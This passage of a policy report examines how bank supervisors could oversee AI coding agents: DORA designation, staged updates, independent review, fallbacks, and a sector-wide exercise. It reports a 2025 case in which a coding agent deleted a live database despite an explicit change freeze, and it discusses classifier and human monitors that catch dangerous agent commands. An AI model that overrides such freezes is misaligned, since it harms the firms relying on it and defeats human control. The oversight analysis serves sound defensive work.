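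The members proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider financial system can observe, test and contain what an AI system does, rather than whether each firm can use it safely. An official from Denmark made a similar point at the Eurofi seminar, saying that DORA strengthens individual institutions but doesn't guarantee that critical services will continue across the sector. Supervisors would still need data from the banks to get a full view, because the supplier doesn't know which of its agent's code reached live systems.

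Designation would also give supervisors a direct relationship with the company that can fix the problem. Only the supplier can withdraw a bad client update or restore an earlier model for all customers, and in an emergency it helps if officials already know whom to call. Pillsbury (2026) reports that nearly a third of the major incidents that financial firms reported under DORA for 2025 resulted from dependence on third parties. That is a reason to deal with suppliers in general, but the figure isn't specific to AI developers, and most of those incidents may not have involved them.

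A common set of tests would also save effort. If fifty banks each audit the same developer, they will ask many of the same questions, and a small bank may get less detailed answers than a large one. A single examination could go deeper, and the supervisors of all fifty banks could use the results. A designated cloud company told the Eurofi seminar that its early dealings with the EU overseers had been constructive. This suggests that the arrangement can work, though the evidence is weak because a company has good reason to be polite about its new supervisor.

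Common tests are more limited for coding agents than for cloud services. An examiner can check a data centre's backup power once on behalf of all its customers. But a coding agent's output depends on each bank's codebase and instructions, so a model that passes the common test may still make a serious mistake at a particular bank. If banks dropped their own checks because the model had passed, they would lose one of the few things that make their errors differ from one another.

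### The case against, and how far it holds

Critics doubt that European authorities can effectively supervise companies whose key staff work in the US. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA's text supports this concern, since the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority, once notified, doesn't object. Even then, the overseer can't use some of its powers there, such as sealing offices and records.

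EIOPA's list of foreign authorities that meet the confidentiality standard for cooperation includes the UK regulators but no American agency. If the overseer can't inspect a US site, it has to rely on whatever documents it can get and record the consequences of not inspecting. The overseer would find it much harder to assess how Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model if it had only documents the company had selected.

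DORA does give the authorities some power over foreign suppliers. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms are barred from using it. The overseer can send its demands to the subsidiary, and a developer would probably cooperate to keep European banks as customers. The objection is therefore a reason to rely less on surprise inspections and to cooperate more closely with US agencies, but there is still a good case for regular information requests.

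European officials worry about the dependence itself as much as the difficulty of supervising it. Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) quotes Steven Maijoor, the head of supervision at the Dutch central bank, who saw "urgency" because greater use of AI means greater reliance on companies outside Europe. A politician at the Eurofi seminar suggested that the US might one day use its companies' systems as part of sanctions. Designating a supplier can't prevent that, because the supplier has to obey its own government whatever a European overseer recommends.

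A second worry is that banks might treat a supplier's designation as proof of quality and review the agent's code less carefully. Under the rules, however, banks remain responsible for their suppliers, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation isn't the same as authorisation. UK rules also forbid a designated supplier from implying that the regulators have endorsed it.

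Such statements may not change how a purchasing department behaves. Simmons & Simmons' *DORA* advises suppliers that volunteering for designation can offer "a competitive edge" by signalling a serious approach to technology risk. If suppliers see it that way, some customers presumably will too. Relying on that signal is most dangerous with coding agents, because the overseer will mostly examine the supplier's security, continuity and governance, while the bank's main exposure may be to mistakes in its own software. Supervisors could reduce the confusion by publishing what they examined and what they left to the banks.

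The same competitive edge could entrench the largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford a €50,000 application fee, but a startup may not have the specialist staff to answer inspectors' questions. If banks prefer designated suppliers, the regime could increase the concentration it was meant to control. AI companies are reportedly interested in joining, which suggests that they see some benefit, although they may simply want one supervisor to replace dozens of customer audits.

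Mandatory designation puts the extra burden on suppliers that many firms already use and leaves small ones alone. A startup below the thresholds can compete without paying for a team to deal with overseers. Whether designation helps or hurts competition depends largely on how banks interpret it. It is too early to tell, since the EU published its first list of designated suppliers only in November 2025.

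The shortage of supervisors is a more immediate obstacle. PayTechLaw reports that the EU authorities planned to begin operational oversight in 2026 with about 30 supervisors of their own. That is fewer than two for each of the 19 suppliers, though national authorities also lend staff to the examination teams. Adding three AI developers would stretch the supervisors further and require different expertise. Someone who can assess a data centre's backup systems may not know how to test whether a new model is more likely than its predecessor to omit a payment's reference number.

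Supervisors would find it difficult to hire because banks and AI companies want the same people. AI Consortium members identified the concentration of talent as a possible systemic problem in itself. With limited staff, supervisors would do better to examine how one or two major developers release updates and report incidents than to attempt a full review of every AI supplier.

### Other ways to reach the supplier

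Critics of designation might point out that the EU already has other powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand evaluations, restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover, wherever the company is based. These sanctions are stronger than those available to a lead overseer under DORA.

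But the AI Act doesn't provide the Commission with a list of which banks use which model, and it covers risks much broader than interruptions to payments. The Commission is short of staff too. Its unit that evaluates the most advanced models employs 36 people, according to The Next Web. It would make sense for the Commission and the financial overseers to share what they learn about a developer's testing, so that the overseers could concentrate on how the agent reaches banks and what happens when it fails.

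Supervisors can also put pressure on the supplier through the banks. On 31 July 2026 the three EU authorities published a statement on how financial firms should manage the technology risks from the most advanced AI models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) tells suppliers to expect closer scrutiny of their security, resilience and subcontracting as a result. In November the ECB recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions (Paperjam, *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*).

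Regulators can already put pressure on a developer through the banks that use its agent, whereas designation takes time. A developer that applied to the EU authorities in January 2027 might not hear back until July, and the UK process takes about six months from a regulator's recommendation. The EU's annual assessment can also be based on the previous year's data, which is a long delay for tools that have spread as quickly as coding agents. But pressure through banks is limited by each bank's bargaining power, and a small lender has little chance of persuading a large AI developer to change how it releases a model.

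The evidence on coding agents alone probably doesn't justify designation yet. No joint failure has occurred, banks disagree about whether the tools support critical functions, and most could replace them fairly quickly. The case for designating a developer is much stronger if its models also run inside many banks' live services. If the authorities designate such a developer, their oversight should cover its coding agent from the start, because an examination limited to chatbots and outages would miss the flaws already in the banks' own code.

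## Choosing what to require

A supervisor can act before an AI developer is designated, because it already supervises the banks that use the developer's agent. It can require banks to report more, restrict their agents, check code differently or practise working without an agent. These measures vary widely in cost, and several would not remove a shared flaw.

### What supervisors were asking for in October 2026

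In the autumn of 2026, US supervisors were mostly asking questions. Anand and colleagues reported on 13 October that three regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 中财网's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), regulators asked whether banks set clear limits on AI systems, approved and monitored their actions, could audit their decisions and could shut them down quickly. They also asked how far banks depended on outside technology suppliers. They had issued no binding new rules.

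US bank examiners had been asking similar questions in routine examinations since at least June, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) adds that examiners stressed human oversight and "kill switches", which stop an AI system immediately, and asked about exit strategies.

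The Bank of England and the ECB concentrated on recovery, pressing banks to improve their recovery plans and keep backups completely separate from their main systems. The ECB had also told banks to close AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October. That order covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). In May, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the EBA was checking with national authorities that bankers adequately oversaw processes increasingly handled by AI.

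These requests suit agents that act in live systems better than agents that write code. A kill switch stops an agent but doesn't remove the code it has already written. A separate backup helps if an agent deletes a database, but if a flawed program has been recording duplicate payments for three weeks, last night's backup contains them too. A bank could meet all these requests and still not know that 19 other banks have the same flaw in their code.

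Many banks also need to improve their basic AI controls. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey that asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risk. Of these, 34% named kill switches and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates this result, because a bank may have some controls in place even in its weakest area.

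### Nine measures compared

In the table, "required" means that EU or UK rules already mandate the measure in some form, and "proposed" means that an authority, advisory group or researcher has suggested it. "Inference" means that the measure follows from the evidence about coding agents, but no authority is known to have proposed it for them.

| Measure | Paths it addresses | Existing power | Main cost | How it can fail | Status |
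|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report model and version | All five, by showing who is exposed | DORA registers, information requests | Data collection | Entries go out of date | Supplier: required in the EU. Version: inference |
| Advance notice and staged updates | Tampered updates, changed models | Contract rules, direct oversight after designation | Slower security fixes | Too many updates count as urgent | Notice of material developments: required for critical functions in the EU. Staging across banks: inference |
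| Fast sharing of incidents | Shared weaknesses, tampered updates, unintended actions | Incident-reporting rules | Staff time, risk of leaks | Banks treat the flaw as a local mistake | Major incidents: required. Near misses: inference |
| Limits on permissions | Unintended actions, tampered updates | Access-control rules | Slower urgent repairs | Staff loosen the settings | Required in general terms |
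| Records of agent-changed code | Shared weaknesses, changed models | DORA's rules on recording changes | Small | Developers paste in unlabelled code | Record of each change: required. Agent and version: inference |
| Independent review | Shared weaknesses, changed models | Rules on testing and approval | Reviewers' time | The same model writes and checks the code | Independent functions: required in the EU. Measured independence: proposed |
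| Tested fallback | Loss of service | Exit, continuity and resilience rules | Drills, retained skills | The drill leaves other agents running | Required for critical functions. A drill without any agent: inference |
| Second supplier | Loss of service | Resilience rules | Security work, integration, practice | Both products share a model or cloud | Proposed by the ECB |
| Cap on shared reliance | All five, by limiting the number of firms | No clear power to set one for a whole sector | Worse tools for some banks | Banks move to a weaker model | Inference |

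The status column mainly describes the EU and the UK. US agencies can ask for much of this through examinations, but their guidance on suppliers isn't binding.

### Finding the exposed firms sooner

Reporting models and versions makes most of the other measures work better, though it doesn't stop flaws. The most useful requirement may be that each bank can report within a day which model versions it used in a given month and on which critical systems. If a version turns out to be faulty, a supervisor can then contact the 14 banks that used it instead of writing to 300. A yearly return wouldn't stay accurate because models change too often.

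A record of which code the agent changed provides half of that answer. EU banks must already record every change to their systems, so adding the agent's name and model version takes little extra work. Firms should keep the record for as long as the code is in use.

Sharing incidents would do more than either record to shorten the life of a shared weakness. Suppose 40 banks have the same omission in their payment code, and each has a 5% chance of noticing it in any month. A bank working alone takes 20 months on average to find it. But if the banks' discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it within a month is:

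1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If that bank tells the others, all 40 can start repairs.

Near misses, such as a flaw that a tester finds before release, are the most useful cases here, but reporting rules focus on major incidents. Banks have little reason to report them and may worry about looking careless. A supervisor could ask for a short confidential notice whenever an agent makes the same serious mistake in two separate tasks. The notice should initially go only to banks and the supplier, since attackers could use it to find unrepaired systems.

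Banks already understand the problem. According to the Bank of England's minutes of an October 2025 meeting, members of the AI Consortium gave the example of several firms using the same models for coding support and ending up with very similar programs.

### Slowing updates and limiting permissions

A supplier can introduce a change in stages, as Anthropic did with auto mode. It made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August, while large organisations and customers who buy through a cloud company could still choose whether to use it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic promised to notify large organisations' administrators before changing their default.

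This gave banks time to prepare, but it staggered the change by customer type. Most large banks buy the same type of plan, so they could all receive an update on the same day. Staggering updates across banks would be better for the financial system. If 20 banks receive an update in four groups of five, a week apart, a fault that takes six days to discover reaches only five banks. The groups should take turns going first, because the first group bears most of the risk.

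Security fixes can't wait three weeks, so they would need a faster route. An attacker who can tamper with an update would want to use it too. The supplier should therefore need a second person's approval to label an update urgent, and should tell banks what changed. Banks can delay many client updates themselves, but only the supplier can release a new system prompt or model version in stages. Before the supplier is designated, a supervisor can only press for this through the banks' contracts.

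Firms can limit an agent's permissions without the supplier's help. Ghanem suggests that a named person define in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and that these actions be easy to reverse. For example, an agent might release a fix to a few servers if it has passed predetermined tests and the system can automatically restore the old version. Changing the code that controls who may log in would need a person's approval.

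Ghanem also cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The company behind the agent restored the data from a backup and later separated development data from live data. Withholding the agent's credentials would have prevented the deletion, but the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could disobey.

Staff can turn off limits that aren't locked, even if they mean no harm. Anthropic found that users started 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. That figure covers all kinds of customers, and banks may lock their settings more tightly than others do. A supervisor should ask whether developers can change the settings, since a written policy won't show this.

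Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to an FSB consultation on good practice in AI, argues that strengths in other areas can't make up for unlimited access to tools or an untested emergency stop. Certavixx may profit from stricter rules, but its argument is sound for live systems, because even excellent documentation won't protect a bank if its agent can delete payment records.

### Why the choice of checker matters

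Independent review is the main defence against a weakness that an agent writes into many banks' code. Suppose the same flaw reaches 20 banks, and each bank's check misses it 10% of the time. If the checks work independently, two banks release the flaw on average. The binomial distribution gives the chance that five or more do:

P(five or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k banks out of 20. The result is about 4%.

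Now suppose all 20 banks use the same checker, and it gives each bank the same answer. On average, two banks still release the flaw, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 do and a 90% chance that none does.

| How the banks check | Average number affected | Chance of five or more | Chance of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own independent check | 2 | 4% | Practically zero |
| All use one checker | 2 | 10% | 10% |
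| Ten use checker A, ten use checker B | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| All use one checker, then each adds its own independent check | 0.2 | 0.4% | Practically zero |

Dividing the banks between two checkers makes the worst case a tenth as likely but nearly doubles the chance that at least ten banks are affected. The last arrangement is by far the safest, so a good shared checker is valuable as an extra layer, as long as banks don't drop their own tests to pay for it.

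### Measuring whether a reviewer is independent

EU rules require independence between departments, but two departments can use the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence between the agent that writes code and whoever or whatever checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is:

P(escape) = average chance of writing the flaw × average chance of missing it + covariance

The covariance measures how much those two chances rise and fall together from task to task. If the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the agent tends to make them, the covariance is positive and more flaws get past review.

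A bank can estimate this effect with a set of test tasks. It counts the flaws in the agent's code, plants other flaws from different sources, and measures how many of each kind the reviewer misses. Suppose the agent's code is flawed in 4% of tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of the planted flaws. If the agent's and reviewer's errors were independent, 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer instead misses 30% of the agent's own flaws, the figure is 1.2%. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 when the errors are independent.

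Ghanem warns that using a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, since two vendors may build on the same base model. A bank should measure the ratio separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. It should also keep the test tasks secret and replace them regularly.

One bank would struggle to do this well, because it would need about 200 flaws of each origin to reliably tell a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. If the agent makes a given type of flaw in 4% of tasks, collecting 200 flaws of that type from the agent would take about 5,000 tasks. Several banks could pool their results, or a supervisor could commission the tests. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment and presents it as a hypothesis that systems built on one model fail together when they write, defend and test software. Banks could try the measure now, but nobody yet knows what ratio a typical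 bank would find.

Some checks avoid the problem because they don't use a language model. A program can deliberately slow a test network, send a payment and count how many arrive. This test will catch a missing reference number whichever model wrote the code, if someone thought to include it. Supervisors or payment operators could publish such tests for all firms to run alongside their own. No automated test can detect that a bank misunderstood the card scheme's rule. Ghanem leaves that judgement to the people responsible for deciding what the software should do.

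### What human approval adds

An experiment by Anthropic gives good reason to doubt that requiring a person to approve everything is the safest option. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with its agent. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

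The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Using both checks instead of the classifier alone would also have added little, raising the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

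A supervisor has to weigh the shared classifier's lower average failure rate against a possibly higher chance that every bank fails at once. Suppose 20 banks' agents all attempt the same dangerous command. With human approvers as weak as these testers, about 17 banks would let it through on average. With the classifier, the average is about two, but if it gives every bank the same answer, there is an 11% chance that all 20 let the command through. If the human approvers act independently, that chance is only about 5%, but five or more banks would almost certainly let the command through. Independence helps little when each check is this weak, so the shared classifier is clearly better here.

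The result doesn't necessarily apply to all human review. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they approved single commands in the middle of other work. A bank's reviewer who spends an hour on a finished change to the payments program would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the agent and used the study to justify its new default, but it still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

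In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. This suggests that people give more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones. The difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some rejected plans were probably safe but unwanted.

Review can also lose its independence when the reviewer has worked closely with the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in statistical analysis worked with a coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

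Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself. The finding matters because developers at fifty banks could each believe they had chosen for themselves how to handle a timeout, when all of them had accepted the same model's preference. A developer who has spent the day with the agent shouldn't be the only person to review its work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents also weakens the skills that oversight needs, while developers leave most of the burden to users. It is a position paper, but the remedy it points to, designing the work around the reviewer, is practical. For critical systems, a supervisor could require reviewers to write down what a change should do and where it might fail before they read the agent's explanation. The bank could also plant faults in the review queue and practise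 some reviews without AI. If reviewers catch only two of 20 planted faults, the bank has learned that its approval step stops few faults, even if every form is signed.

### Whether to require a second supplier

A second supplier protects a firm mainly against an outage, a price rise or a change in terms at the first. In November 2026 the ECB recommended fallbacks across several providers and regions. The benefit depends on how separate the suppliers really are.

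Suppose each of two models is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

If 10% of each model's downtime comes from a cloud that hosts both, the two models are down together for at least 4.4 hours a year, about 20 times as long as if their outages were independent. A bank that bought a second model as a backup would lose most of the benefit by running both on the same cloud.

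The second product also gives attackers another way in. If each supplier has a 1% chance of sending out a tampered update in a year, a bank that installs both products has almost a 2% chance of receiving one. The bank also has a second set of credentials to protect and another company with access to its code. An unused licence may be cheap when the supplier charges by use, but security reviews, integration and regular practice cost money from the start.

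The second model guards against shared weaknesses better by reviewing the first model's code than by writing code itself. Ghanem cites experiments by Ron and colleagues in which taking the majority answer of three programs reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. Banks don't run three versions of their payments program, but the result shows that different models can catch some of one another's errors. But in the contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have produced.

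A supervisor should require each bank to show that it can repair a critical service within its impact tolerance while its main model is unavailable. This would be better than requiring a contract with a second supplier. A bank with enough skilled programmers could make the repair by hand, though another might need a second supplier. A drill would be better evidence that a bank can make the repair than a second contract that nobody has used. Two one-day drills a year for ten developers would take 20 working days.

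### Whether to cap shared reliance

A cap on how many banks may use the same model would directly limit how many could fail together. There is a precedent, since banking supervisors already limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower. But whether a bank could use a model under the cap would depend on what other banks had chosen, not just on its own books, so a supervisor would have to decide which banks must stop using it.

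Banks that a cap forces to switch models might also get a worse tool. Suppose 14 of 20 banks use model X, and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious software failure in a year. The other six use model Y, and each has a 1% chance. The expected number of failures is 14 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.13 a year. If a cap moves four banks from X to Y, the largest group that one model's flaw could hit falls from 14 banks to ten, but the expected number of ordinary failures rises by about 15%, to 0.15 a year.

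That trade could make sense for payments if the extra four banks would turn a manageable disruption into a disaster. Nobody has the data to show where that point lies, so a cap would be premature. A trigger for extra duties would be easier to defend, and it would let banks keep the best tool. For example, if banks that handle more than half of payments had code from one model in their payment systems, they would have to strengthen their independent tests and take part in a joint exercise.

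### From Parliament's call for AI stress tests to a sector exercise

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

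The Bank rejected the criticism but accepted part of the idea. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable. She described work on how AI could affect the economy and markets, and on whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together. The Bank was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

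That last strand is the most relevant to coding agents. A test of market shocks would measure losses on shares and bonds, but it wouldn't show how long 20 banks need to find and repair the same omission. Breeden also pointed to two severe but plausible scenarios that an industry group had published for firms to use in their own tests. Both involve attackers using new AI technologies, so neither starts with a mistake by the banks' own agents.

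Existing exercises provide most of what regulators would need to run one about a coding flaw. UK authorities and firms hold a sector-wide simulation called SIMEX every two years, and the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test used a scenario in which retail payment data became unreliable. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack on the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test. DORA also lets the EU authorities develop joint crisis exercises with cyberattack scenarios. A coding-flaw exercise would fit DORA's wording more easily if the scenario had attackers discover the flaw halfway through.

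An exercise for coding agents could use the missing reference number as its scenario. At each of 20 banks, a few people who take no part in the response would prepare a test copy of the bank's payment system. At 12 of the banks, they would plant the omission in the code, written differently each time. The other eight would have clean code, but their responders wouldn't know that. The payment network would then slow down, and the 12 banks would start to send duplicate payments. Four hours later, the supplier of the most widely used agent would become unavailable, so the banks would have to try their fallbacks.

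**Participants.** The 20 banks should together handle most of the country's payments and include a few small ones, which have fewer programmers to spare. The payment operator, the central bank, the supervisors, the AI developer and the cloud providers that host its model would also take part. A supplier without a designation might refuse, in which case banks could require participation in their contracts with it. If only the banks took part, nobody would learn whether the developer can tell its customers which of them used a particular version.

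The live part of the exercise could last two working days, after several months of preparation. Banks would know the fortnight but not the day. The simulated failure should begin on the morning of a payday, so that the end-of-day deadline matters. Organisers should repeat the exercise within a year, because the banks will probably have changed models by then.

**Measures and pass marks.** The marks below are only a starting point, and a supervisor should adjust them after a trial run.

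| What to measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first correct diagnosis to a warning at every bank | Two hours |
| Time for each bank to list its agent-changed payment code, with model versions | One working day |
| Repair of the service without the main agent | Within each bank's own impact tolerance |
| Share of the day's critical payments completed across the system | At least 95% by the end of the day |
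| Correction of duplicate payments | All identified by the end of the second day |
| Quality of the repairs | No new serious fault in a hidden set of tests |

The system-wide mark covers the joint disruption that banks' own limits miss, and the hidden tests should catch new faults in rushed corrections.

The remedy for a failed mark should depend on its cause. If one bank can't find its agent-written code, it has to improve its records. If every bank switches to the same backup model and it becomes too slow to use, the supervisor would have to negotiate reserved capacity with the supplier or make sure enough banks can do the repair by hand, because ordering each bank to rewrite its exit plan won't add capacity.
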